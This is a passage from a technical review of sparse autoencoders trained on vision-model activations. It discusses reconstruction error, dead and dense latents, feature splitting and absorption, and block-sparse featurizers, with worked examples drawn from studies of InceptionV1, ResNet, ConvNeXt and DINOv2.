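If these errors are ratios of lengths, as the name "relative ℓ2" suggests, the methods left 44%, 32% and 29% of the squared length unexplained. Most of the improvement therefore came with the first 11 directions. The errors were larger on two other convolutional classifiers, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2, but the three methods ranked the same.

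SAEs have since replaced these small dictionaries with ones that have more directions than channels. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on ConvNeXt activations from all of ImageNet. Each of the 50 training passes covered more than 60 million vectors, about 160 times as many as in Sharma's study. The standard dictionary had 10,240 latents, five times the number of channels (2,048). At equal sparsity, three types of SAE reconstructed the activations better than two variants of NMF did.

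The paper plots the ConvNeXt errors but lists explained variance only for the vision transformer DINOv2. There, a TopK SAE with 2,000 latents, about 200 of which fired on each vector, reached 0.895, and the better NMF variant reached 0.674. Sharma's SAE scored much higher, at 0.9978, but the two SAEs differ in network, images and dictionary size, and perhaps in L0, so the gap does not show which one is better.

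It is also unclear whether the activations were standardised. The paper states that they were, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found no centring or standardising in the paper's public notebook or software library. The published results may have come from other code. If they came from the public code, the plotted ConvNeXt errors are in raw units, and high-variance channels dominate them.

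Brzozowski and Chung also measured the size of the offset in DINOv2. Before centring, the centres of activation clusters had an average cosine similarity of 0.298 with each other, and after centring it was close to zero. The similarity before centring means that when each centre is scaled to length 1, about 30% of the centres' squared length lies along a shared offset. A dictionary that returned only this offset would score about 0.3 if the score were measured from zero. The R² formula in *Archetypal SAE* avoids this problem because it measures from the mean.

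Fel and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries contain the directions that the classifier's final layer uses. For each class, they measured how closely the final layer's weights aligned with the nearest dictionary direction, where 1 is a perfect match. For ConvNeXt, the average for TopK SAEs stayed at about 0.17 as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,000 latents. A dictionary of 32,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions would reach about 0.09. For ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.23 to 0.31.

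The paper's own variant, the archetypal SAE, builds each direction as a weighted average of cluster centres and allows a small deviation from it. With the largest dictionaries, its alignment with the classifier's directions reached 0.56 on ConvNeXt and 0.62 on ResNet-50, and on DINOv2 it reconstructed activations about as well as TopK. Two dictionaries with similar explained variance can therefore differ greatly in how closely they match the directions a classifier uses. Some of this alignment probably comes from the construction, since late activations cluster by class and the class weights should point roughly towards those clusters. Low alignment doesn't mean the reconstruction has lost the class information, because several latents together can reproduce a direction that none of them matches alone.

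### The ResNet sweep

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) varied the settings more widely. They trained ReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on a ResNet with expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. They tried seven penalty weights from 0.1 to 100 and seven values of k from 4 to 256. The SAEs' input was one vector per image from the network's final layer, so the results do not describe a feature map with separate positions.

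The trade-off between error and sparsity, which the paper shows only as curves, was very similar for all SAE types and expansion factors. Making the dictionary four times as wide apparently did little to improve the trade-off, which suggests that the number of latents allowed to fire limited reconstruction more than the total number of latents did.

Olson and colleagues found the ResNet easier to reconstruct than DINOv2 or CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They attribute this to the ResNet's features being specific to ImageNet. The difference could also come from the scale of the activations, because their error is the mean squared difference per channel, not divided by the variance. If one network's activations are ten times smaller than another's, its error is a hundred times smaller at the same explained variance.

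The results also can't be carried over to feature maps, because a ResNet's final vector is normally an average over all positions. A feature with strength 5 at only one of 49 positions averages to about 0.1. An L1 penalty with weight 0.5 removes any isolated feature weaker than 0.25, so it would remove this one. An SAE trained on separate positions would receive the feature at full strength.

To test how much useful information the latents keep, Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on latents obtained with a penalty weight of 0.5 and an expansion factor of 8. For the ResNet, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.1% with the original vectors to 78.3% with the latents, and accuracy on sketches of the same classes fell from 28.8% to 25.4%. For DINOv2, accuracy rose slightly on both. The ResNet latents had therefore lost some class information, or at least made it harder for a linear classifier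 to use, even though the ResNet vectors seemed the easiest to reconstruct.

### Adversarially trained ResNets

Gorton and Lewis used reconstruction error as an indirect measure of superposition. They were studying adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes that cause a classifier to fail. Adversarial training trains a network on such images to make it more robust. If attacks exploit the interference between overlapping features, robust networks should have less superposition.

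The hypothesis held in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, where superposition can be measured directly from the weights. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real network the features are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis assumed that more superposition would increase an SAE's reconstruction error.

Gorton and Lewis compared four ResNet-18s, one with ordinary training and three trained against attacks of increasing size. For each network they trained TopK SAEs with k = 8, 16 and 32. At the same k, the more robust networks consistently had lower error, though the paper plots the values without listing them. They standardised the activations with each network's own mean and standard deviation, so a robust network could not get a lower error just by having smaller activations.

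The paper lists stage widths that fit a ResNet-50 and not a ResNet-18, which makes the errors harder to interpret. If the first stage has 64 channels, as in a ResNet-18, k = 32 is half the number of channels and good reconstruction is easy, but k = 32 is only an eighth of the listed 256.

Gorton and Lewis also measured L0 on 100,000 images, with and without attacks. The values are above 32, so they presumably come from the L1 SAEs that the paper also describes. The single-step attack changes the image once, while the repeated attack makes many small changes and is usually stronger.

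| Layer | Clean images | Single-step attack | Repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

On clean images, L0 nearly quadruples from the first stage to the last, and the repeated attack raises it there by a further factor of 2.8. Gorton and Lewis interpret this further increase as interference, meaning that the attack activates many overlapping features at once. But an attack that changes the predicted class should also produce real evidence for the wrong class in the last stage, which would activate more latents without any interference. Attacked images may also produce activations unlike those the SAE was trained on, which could push more latents above their thresholds.

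Lower error also may not mean less superposition, because at least two other changes in a network could lower it. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition gives an SAE more features to represent, more of them active at once, and more interference between them. They know of no other change that would lower the error.

Reconstruction error can fall because fewer features are active at the same time, even in a layer without superposition. Suppose a layer has 64 channels and 64 perpendicular features, and the SAE uses at most 8 features at a time (k = 8). If 16 equally strong features are active at a position, the SAE loses half of the activation's squared norm. If adversarial training reduces the number of active features to 8, the SAE can represent them all, and the error falls to zero.

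Stronger correlation between channels can also lower the unexplained share of variance, and standardising does not remove it. If every pair of 64 standardised channels has a correlation of ρ, the dominant direction holds (1 + 63ρ)/64 of the variance, which is 11% for ρ = 0.1 and 51% for ρ = 0.5. If the SAE reconstructs this direction perfectly and always misses 20% of the rest, the total unexplained share falls from 17.7% to 9.8% as the correlation rises, even though the SAE is no better at representing anything outside the dominant direction. Measuring the principal components of all four networks would show whether this happened.

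Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features in another ResNet-18 from how evenly activity is spread over an SAE's latents. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, adversarial training reduced this number by up to half in early layers but increased it up to fourfold in deep ones. More robust networks therefore do not always have fewer features by this measure. However, the measure could mislead because all the SAEs used the same penalty weight. If adversarial training changed the scale of the activations, the penalty would suppress a different number of latents even if the features stayed the same.

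The two studies may still be compatible. Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks and narrower networks shifted the effect of adversarial training towards fewer features. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is much harder than CIFAR-10, so a reduction throughout the network would fit this pattern. Applying both measures to the same ImageNet networks would test this explanation.

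## Counts of how often latents fire: dead and dense latents

Explained variance combines all latents into one number, so an SAE can score well even if half its latents never fire. To find these latents, researchers count how often each latent fires over a large set of inputs. This doesn't require knowing the network's true features, but the result depends on how many inputs they use and whether they count each position or each whole image as an input.

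### Thresholds and positions

Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired on 10 million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also uses a threshold of 10 million activations. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, test for dead latents on only 100,000 held-out examples. A latent that fires on one vector in 100,000 has a 37% chance of looking dead in that test, but would almost certainly fire within 10 million vectors. They found that the share of dead latents levelled off at about 100,000 examples, so few of their latents can have fired that rarely.

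Vectors from the same image's feature map are not independent. Ten million vectors come from about 204,000 images if the grid has 7 × 7 positions, but from only 3,200 if it has 56 × 56, as in the first stage of a ResNet. A latent that fires in one image out of 5,000 would have a 53% chance of looking dead on the 56 × 56 grid and almost no chance on the 7 × 7 grid. Small datasets also repeat inputs. Sharma's training photographs yield 392,000 vectors, so a threshold of 10 million would cover the same photographs about 25 times.

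A dense latent, as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, define it, fires on more than 10% of tokens. In a convolutional network, the same latent can be dense when counted over images and sparse when counted over positions:

| Firing pattern on a 7 × 7 grid | Share of positions | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| One position in every image | 2% | 100% |
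| 1% of positions, scattered independently | 1% | 39% |
| Every position in 1% of images | 1% | 1% |

The share of positions where a latent fires determines how much it adds to L0, and the share of images where it fires shows whether its firing helps to tell one image from another.

### How a latent loses its gradient

A latent's encoder value is a = w·(x − b) + e, where w is its row of encoder weights. Training changes each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that parameter. A latent dies as follows:

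1. On some input, a is negative, so the ReLU sets the latent's output z to zero.
2. A small change in w or e would leave z at zero, so their gradients are zero.
3. The gradient of the latent's decoder direction is proportional to z, so it is zero too.
4. If this happens on every input, the latent's own parameters stop changing.

An L1 penalty can start this process by pushing e down each time the latent fires. A latent that contributes too little to the reconstruction then fires less and less until it stops. In a TopK SAE, even a latent with a positive value gets no gradient if it never ranks among the k largest. A dead latent can recover only if other parameters change, such as the shared offset b or the weights of the latents that outrank it.

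### Activation outliers

Simon and colleagues found that many latents are dead before training starts. The cause is channels with a large and nearly constant value. If μ is the mean activation and b and e start at zero, the encoder value splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input. Suppose one channel stays near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that channel gets about 10 from it and fires on every input. With a weight of −0.01, it gets about −10 and never fires.

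The size of the problem depends on γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ contains the standard deviation of each channel. The encoder's initial directions are random, so the constant part follows roughly a normal distribution across latents, with a spread γ times that of the varying part. A latent is dead if its constant part is so negative that even the largest of N fluctuations can't lift it above zero. For N = 100,000, the largest fluctuation is about 4.26 standard deviations. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the dead shares are:

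ReLU: Φ(−4.26/γ)

TopK: Φ(t − 4.26/γ)

Here t reflects the higher bar that a latent must clear to rank among the k largest. It is about 2.42 for k = 64 and 8,192 latents. The formulas give these shares at initialisation:

| γ | Dead with ReLU | Dead with TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |

Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and DNA models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents dead through ReLU and 0.89 with the share dead through TopK. With the same SAE settings, almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The vision models were all transformers, so the study provides no direct evidence about convolutional image networks.

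Training can repair this damage, because b can learn the mean, but it does so slowly. In synthetic tests with γ at 5 or below, b came within about 1% of the mean in 200,000 steps. With γ at 30 or above, b had covered only 50–70% of the distance to the mean after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead. Initializing b to the mean avoids this delay, and on AlphaFold3 it lowered the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5%.

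Centring alone can leave latents dead when a few directions hold nearly all the variance, because only latents aligned with those directions can rank among the k largest. In Evo1, a DNA model built mostly from one-dimensional convolutions, four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were dead at initialisation even after centring. Whitening, which rescales all principal components to equal variance, prevented these deaths. The study doesn't test whether the convolutions cause the variance to be so concentrated.

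### Reviving dead latents

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in language-model SAEs trained without any remedy. With two remedies, 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were still dead, which is more than a million.

Their first remedy sets the encoder's initial weights to the transpose of the decoder's, so that each latent starts out responding to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The second adds an auxiliary loss, which is the error in reconstructing the main reconstruction's residual from the dead latents with the highest encoder values. This gives some dead latents a gradient again, but Simon and colleagues point out that the auxiliary reconstruction also applies a ReLU, so latents with negative values still get none. In their experiments, the auxiliary loss mainly prevented further deaths during training. On a layer of the protein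 model ESM3, it reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 25%, while centring kept it near zero.

Resampling replaces dead latents. For each one, the procedure in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) draws a random activation and computes that activation's residual. It scales the residual to length 1 to get the latent's new decoder direction, sets the encoder weights to a tenth of that direction, and resets the threshold to zero. On a feature map, uniform random draws would mostly pick background positions, so many revived latents might represent backgrounds. Drawing positions with probability proportional to their squared error would direct the revived latents towards what the SAE reconstructs worst.

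More recent SAEs often have few dead latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at its recorded checkpoints, with an auxiliary loss that switches on only when a latent has died. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the SAE's weights during training. On the language models Pythia and Gemma, this reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to near zero without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

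### The dispute over dense latents

Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are a training failure. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the sparsity penalty permits them. They studied JumpReLU SAEs, which set values below a learned threshold to zero and are trained with a penalty proportional to L0, the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. One latent that fires on half of inputs therefore adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire once in a thousand inputs.

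They therefore added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. If the penalty for a latent with frequency f is f + f²/0.1, for example, the dense latent's penalty is 3.0 and the 500 rare latents' penalties total 0.505. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, this kind of penalty removed most dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse at the same L0. Average interpretability, weighted by how often each latent fires, stayed the same or improved.

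A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that proposes the penalty, objects that dense latents might be the basis directions of a subspace that the model uses all the time. If so, splitting them into latents that fire less often would take the dictionary further from the model's features, even if interpretability scores rose.

Sun and colleagues tested this idea on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

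Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction. Because an SAE's latents can't be negative, it needs two to represent a quantity that varies above and below its mean, one for each side, and each may fire up to half the time. Some pairs had an identifiable role, such as tracking the distance from the start of a sentence or regulating how uncertain the model's prediction is.

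This is good evidence that the activations contain dense signals, but weaker evidence that each dense latent matches one of them. The control removed the same number of latents but not necessarily the same amount of variance, so the result could partly reflect the SAE's tendency to use dense latents for high-variance directions. However, only one pair consistently matched a leading principal component, which counts against that explanation. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random initializations agreed on the dense subspace but not on the latents within it. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

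Both sides could therefore be right. The activations can contain a dense signal, and a suitable penalty can still make the SAE represent it with many latents that fire less often, with little increase in reconstruction error. Removing dense latents would then improve the firing counts without bringing the dictionary closer to the network's features.

### Counts for convolutional networks

Four studies of SAEs on convolutional classifiers describe choices that could affect dead latents, but none of their main texts gives a count of dead or dense latents.

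| Study | Activations | Choice that may affect dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gorton | InceptionV1, early layers | Samples large activations more often |
| Bozoukov | InceptionV1, mixed4a to mixed4e | Uses the same weights for encoder and decoder |
| Olson and colleagues | ResNet, final vector | Raises the L1 penalty gradually at the start |
| Sharma | ConvNeXt-Tiny, last feature map | Subtracts the mean activation |

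Gorton comes closest to reporting a result, writing in a footnote that something, apparently the sampling, "seemed to help avoid dead neurons". Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, chose TopK and shared weights to avoid dead latents, citing the 90% figure from language models, but doesn't report how many latents died.

L0 limits the number of dense latents. The firing frequencies add up to L0, so fewer than 10 × L0 latents can each fire on more than 10% of vectors. Bozoukov's k of 32 therefore allows fewer than 320 dense latents among the 8,192 for mixed4a, if all latents share the same input. For the last stage of Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18, where L0 was 126, the limit is 1,260. The actual counts may be lower, and L0 doesn't show how many latents are dead.

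### Possible causes in convolutional networks

Without counts, explanations for dead and dense latents in convolutional networks remain hypotheses. One possible cause is the positive mean that a ReLU gives every channel. If a channel's values before the ReLU follow a standard normal distribution, its values afterwards have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. If all channels are alike, γ is about 0.68, which is too low for the formulas above to predict many dead latents, though channels that are almost always on would raise γ.

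Average pooling could raise γ much further, because it preserves the mean but reduces the variation. If the 49 positions of a 7 × 7 grid were independent, pooling would increase γ sevenfold, to about 4.8, and a ReLU SAE would start with 19% of its latents dead. Neighbouring positions are correlated, so the real increase should be smaller. Still, an SAE trained on the pooled ResNet vectors that Olson and colleagues used may be more prone to dead latents than one trained on a feature map. The ReLU encoder they describe also subtracts no offset, so a latent whose values are always negative would have no way to recover. Sharma's centring rules out this cause, but the 8,192 latents outnumber the training photographs, so many could be dead or fire on only a few images.

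Plain backgrounds could produce dense latents, especially after centring. Suppose 80% of positions have an activation of zero and the rest average v. The overall mean is 0.2v, so subtracting it turns every background position into −0.2v. If the SAE's offset stays at the mean, a latent pointing along −v would fire on 80% of positions to restore the background to zero, but no such latent is needed if the offset can move to zero. Training on selected positions can hide this effect. Bozoukov used the ten largest activations per image, about 5% of a 14 × 14 grid, so firing frequencies measured on that sample would differ from those on whole images.

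Brightness is another candidate. It varies above and below its mean at every position, so a layer that encodes it could produce a pair of opposite latents like those in language models. Researchers could test this by brightening and darkening the same photographs and checking whether firing shifts from one latent to the other.

Padding could have a similar effect at image borders. Convolutional layers usually surround the feature map with zeros so that filters can be applied at its edges, and a latent might respond to those zeros in every image. Border positions make up 7% of a 56 × 56 grid, 27% of a 14 × 14 grid and 49% of a 7 × 7 grid, so a latent that fired at every border position and nowhere else would fall below the 10% threshold in an early layer and far above it in a late one. A map of how often each latent fires at each grid position, across many images, would show this pattern as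 a frame around the edge.

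## Experiments that vary dictionary width and sparsity: feature splitting

The InceptionV1 channel mixed3b/n/359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. It is a natural candidate for superposition, because a network with too few channels could use one for two curves that rarely appear in the same place. Gorton identified the three SAE latents that contribute most to this channel. Two each respond to a single curve, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The third responds to both curves, as the channel does.

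Gorton suspected that the double-curve latent was an error of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve latent's maximum value fell and those of the two single-curve latents grew. Shrinkage can't explain the growth, because a stronger penalty pulls every latent towards zero.

A small example suggests why the penalty might have this effect. Suppose the first curve's direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the second's is (0, 0.8, 0.6), where the last coordinate is the shared channel. The SAE can represent the first curve exactly with one latent at a value of 1, or with a latent along the first channel at 0.8 and a double-curve latent along the shared channel at 0.6. The values sum to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so a stronger penalty favours the single-curve latent. If the two curves often occurred together, the penalty would instead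 favour one latent for the pair, which would need a value of about 1.65, while two single-curve latents would need a total of 2. The double-curve latent's decline therefore suggests that the two curves seldom occur at the same position.

The experiment shows that the double-curve latent depends on the SAE's settings as well as on the network. But three penalties are too few to tell whether it would eventually disappear, and a stronger penalty also removes weak features. A maximum activation comes from a single position in a single image, so it doesn't measure how often a latent fires. Gorton also had to match latents between separately trained dictionaries, and without repeated runs, some of the trend could be due to random initialisation. A single channel, which Gorton presents as an example, is also not enough to establish how common such latents are.

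### Curve latents that fill gaps

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are probably its best-studied channels. Each prefers curves of one orientation, and there are gaps between these orientations where no channel responds strongly. Gorton drew synthetic curves with many orientations and radii and recorded how channels and latents responded. Some latents closely matched known curve detectors, and others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps.

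The network may have a separate feature for each of these orientations but spread it over several channels, in which case the extra latents are detectors that researchers overlook when they study one channel at a time. Alternatively, the network may represent orientation continuously, and the SAE may divide the range into a number of pieces that depends on its size and sparsity penalty. The extra latents would then describe real activity, but their number and boundaries would be arbitrary.

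Training an SAE with an L1 penalty can produce such latents even if the network has no separate feature for them, because extra latents can lower the penalty even when the reconstruction is already perfect. The earlier circle calculation is an example.

Training SAEs of several widths would help separate the two explanations. If the network has a fixed number of curve features, the number of distinct preferred orientations should stop growing once each feature has a latent. If the SAE is tiling a continuous range, the number should keep growing and each latent should respond to a narrower range of orientations. Gorton used only one width for this layer, 768 latents, so the result fits both explanations.

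Even a plateau would need careful interpretation, because SAEs can also plateau on a continuous feature. In simulations by Michaud and colleagues, once the strength of such a feature varied, SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. Retraining at the same width with different random seeds would provide a further check. Fixed features should produce the same preferred orientations each time, whereas the boundaries between arbitrary pieces of a continuous feature could move.

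The closest available comparison at a second width is the 7,680-latent InceptionV1 SAE described earlier, which covers the whole of mixed3b. Michaud and colleagues don't count the curve orientations it represents, and its many near-duplicate latents do not necessarily tile a continuous feature. In some SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE and found that none of the neighbours activated at any point in more than 250 million tokens. The pairs were therefore a by-product of training, although they speculate that the SAE may have started to tile a continuous feature earlier in training. They report no such check for InceptionV1.

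The type of SAE also affects the number of duplicates. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained dictionaries of 3,072 latents on the vision transformer DINOv2, with an L0 of about 32. On average, the ReLU SAE had 26 duplicate latents, the TopK SAE had 3, and an SAE based on matching pursuit had 352. None had dead latents. A sweep that included duplicates when counting curve latents could therefore get different counts from different types of SAE on the same network.

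### Absorption, which reconstruction error can miss

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives an example of feature splitting in language models. A small SAE has one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, and larger SAEs have separate latents for its digits and its letters.

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent remains in the dictionary. It stops firing only in the cases that a narrower latent now covers. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, describes a latent for words that start with S. This latent might not fire on "short" and "small" because latents for those particular words already carry the information.

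Absorption could also happen in InceptionV1, though Gorton doesn't test for it. Gorton's SAE splits another mixed3b channel, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side, into a latent for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries at the same orientation. A two-feature version of this case shows how absorption would work. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents the boundary and the second represents the fur, so that a plain boundary produces (4, 0) and a fur boundary produces (4, 3).

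| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Broad latent's direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Narrow latent's direction | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Values at a plain boundary | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Values at a fur boundary | 4 and 3 | 0 and 5 |
| Squared error at either boundary | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of values at a fur boundary | 7 | 5 |
| Latents firing at a fur boundary | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, so explained variance can't distinguish them. The L1 penalty favours absorption because the values sum to 5 instead of 7, and TopK favours it because it frees a latent for something else. But with absorption, the boundary latent doesn't fire at any fur boundary, so someone using it to find boundaries would miss all the fur ones.

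An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern. With weights of (1, −4/3), the boundary latent's value is 4 at a plain boundary and 0 at a fur boundary. Partial absorption also lowers the penalty. If the narrow latent absorbs half of the boundary's strength, the latents' values sum to about 5.6. Jin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty falls in this way for any two perpendicular features if the narrow one occurs only with the broad one.

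Reconstruction error would reveal the absorption if fur also occurred without a boundary. The activation would then be (0, 3), which separate latents reconstruct exactly. The absorbing dictionary does best by setting its narrow latent to 1.8, which still leaves a squared error of 5.76 out of 9. Absorption therefore avoids extra reconstruction error only in a strict hierarchy, where the narrow feature never occurs without the broad one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". A missing broad latent is thus weak evidence that the network lacks the broad feature.

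Jin and colleagues try to reverse this preference by adding a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. For pairs of latents with similar directions, it sums each latent's squared values over the batch and takes the square root. For nine plain boundaries and one fur boundary, these square roots add up to about 15.6 with separate latents and 17 with absorption, so the penalty is lower with separate latents. The reversal depends on how strong and how common the two features are. In a language-model SAE with 65,536 latents, the condition for reversal held for 88.1% of 4,555 pairs with absorption.

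### Fragmented regions in a vision transformer

On a feature map, absorption could leave holes in the region where a latent fires. Mencattini and colleagues describe such holes in SAEs trained on DINOv2. A latent may cover most of an object but miss patches in the middle, and neighbouring patches of the same region may activate different latents. The usual SAE loss doesn't depend on position, so it doesn't favour one latent that covers the whole region over several that cover scattered pieces.

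Spatial-SAE divides each latent's value into a smooth part and a local part. Training penalises differences between neighbouring positions in the smooth part, while the local part can represent boundaries and small objects. On synthetic data, this split improved recovery of the known features in 288 of 300 settings. The data had the smooth-plus-local structure that Spatial-SAE assumes, so these results show how much the method can help when its assumption is correct.

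On real DINOv2 activations, Mencattini and colleagues added the method to four types of SAE. In all four, the latents matched visual concepts better and covered more coherent regions. Reconstruction became worse, mainly in fine spatial detail, which they consider unimportant for concepts. Losing this detail could matter more in the early layers of a convolutional network, where the features of interest are thin edges and curves.

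### Continuous features in a language model

In the synthetic tests described earlier, Bhalla and colleagues found that a small, fixed group of latents covered a whole shape only at an intermediate value of k. This value was about 4 for SAEs with 512 latents trained on sums of points from 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space.

The same team then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with expansion factors of 8 and 16 and L0 values of 64, 128 and 256. They kept only SAEs with an explained variance above 0.85. For each continuous concept, such as temperature or the days of the week, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only after they had added many more latents than the concept had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired for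 years with the same last digit and others that indicated the decade. An SAE could therefore reconstruct activations well without representing the concept with a small, fixed group of latents.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents for three concepts, with three latents per concept. Grouping by similar decoder directions failed, while two methods based on which latents fire together separated the concepts most clearly. This is a small test on a language model, but it suggests that a search for near-duplicate directions in InceptionV1 could miss tiling, because latents for neighbouring ranges of orientation need not point in nearly the same direction. The search could also mistake duplicates for tiling.

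### Giving each feature a small subspace

A block-sparse featurizer replaces single latents with blocks of several directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions. In two, the encoder computes a value for every direction, measures the length of each block's vector of values, and keeps the k blocks with the longest vectors. The third shrinks every block's vector and removes the blocks whose length falls to zero. Values within a block can be negative, so a block can cover its whole subspace.

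One block with two directions is enough to represent a feature that varies around a circle. At angle φ, the block's values are cos φ and sin φ. The vector they form always has length 1, so the same block fires at every angle, and the two values give the position on the circle. The block therefore separates the feature's strength from its variation, whereas an SAE may represent a change of angle by switching from one latent to another.

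Fel, Kowal and Byun tested this on synthetic sums of known shapes in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They matched each shape to a single block and measured how much of the shape's variance the block recovered. Their three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the best possible score of 0.99, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. They let the SAE use as many of its best latents as the block had directions, so its low score doesn't come from comparing a whole block with one latent. The score shows that a small group of the SAE's latents didn't isolate each shape, though the SAE may still have reconstructed the activations.

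Real activations make the comparison harder because their true features are unknown. On the vision transformer DINOv3, Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers with dictionaries of 4,096 to 32,768 blocks. Reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and more directions per block. This improvement alone doesn't show that blocks are better, because 16 active blocks of three directions use 48 numbers, while an SAE with k = 16 uses 16.

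To account for this, Fel and colleagues estimated how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Choosing 16 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits, while choosing 48 latents out of 12,288 takes about 449. Descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block when those directions were perpendicular, and with one to three when they were unconstrained, so single directions sometimes did as well as blocks. They consider the general advantage of blocks more reliable than any particular block size.

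### Curves in InceptionV1 as a single block

In the same paper, Fel and colleagues found one 16-dimensional block in InceptionV1 that stayed active at every curve orientation, including those in the gaps between the curve detector channels. They conclude that the curve channels and the SAE's curve latents are fragments of one continuous representation, and that the number of latents is an artefact of the SAE.

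They also split the block's response into harmonics, components that repeat a whole number of times as a curve turns through 360°. A response that traced a plain circle would contain only the first harmonic. The table gives each harmonic's share of the variance. Its last row is a separate calculation for evenly spaced channels with bell-shaped responses, each with a standard deviation of 20°.

| Response | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
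|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's activations | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The block's reconstruction | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| A circle plus noise, passed through the block | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Channels with 20° tuning, calculated | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

The test with a circle and noise shows that the higher harmonics come from the network, not the block. But the last row shows that a family of ordinary curve detectors, each tuned to its own orientation, would produce almost the same harmonics as InceptionV1's activations. The harmonics therefore don't show that the network handles orientation as a single quantity. Later layers might use the whole subspace, or they might respond to a few particular orientations within it.

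The block makes it less likely that the gap-filling latents are a fixed set of missing detectors, since the network's response varies continuously through the gaps. Each harmonic spans two dimensions, so the first three span six. At two latents per dimension, an SAE in a width sweep could therefore stop adding curve latents at about 12 even if the network has no set of 12 curve features.

The second harmonic suggests another explanation for double-curve detectors. A direction in its plane responds equally to two orientations 180° apart, which Fel and colleagues use to explain why some curve channels' responses repeat every 180°. If the two orientations of mixed3b/n/359 are also 180° apart, its double-curve latent may follow this harmonic instead of mistakenly merging two features. Neither Gorton nor Fel and colleagues test this explanation for that channel.

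### Width sweeps on convolutional networks

Existing width sweeps on convolutional networks don't settle the question, because they don't count split features. Olson and colleagues compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 on a ResNet, but used only one vector per image. Their main plot comparing the three sizes shows similar error curves, but it is for DINOv2 rather than the ResNet. Similar error doesn't rule out splitting, since the two dictionaries in the boundary example have exactly the same error.

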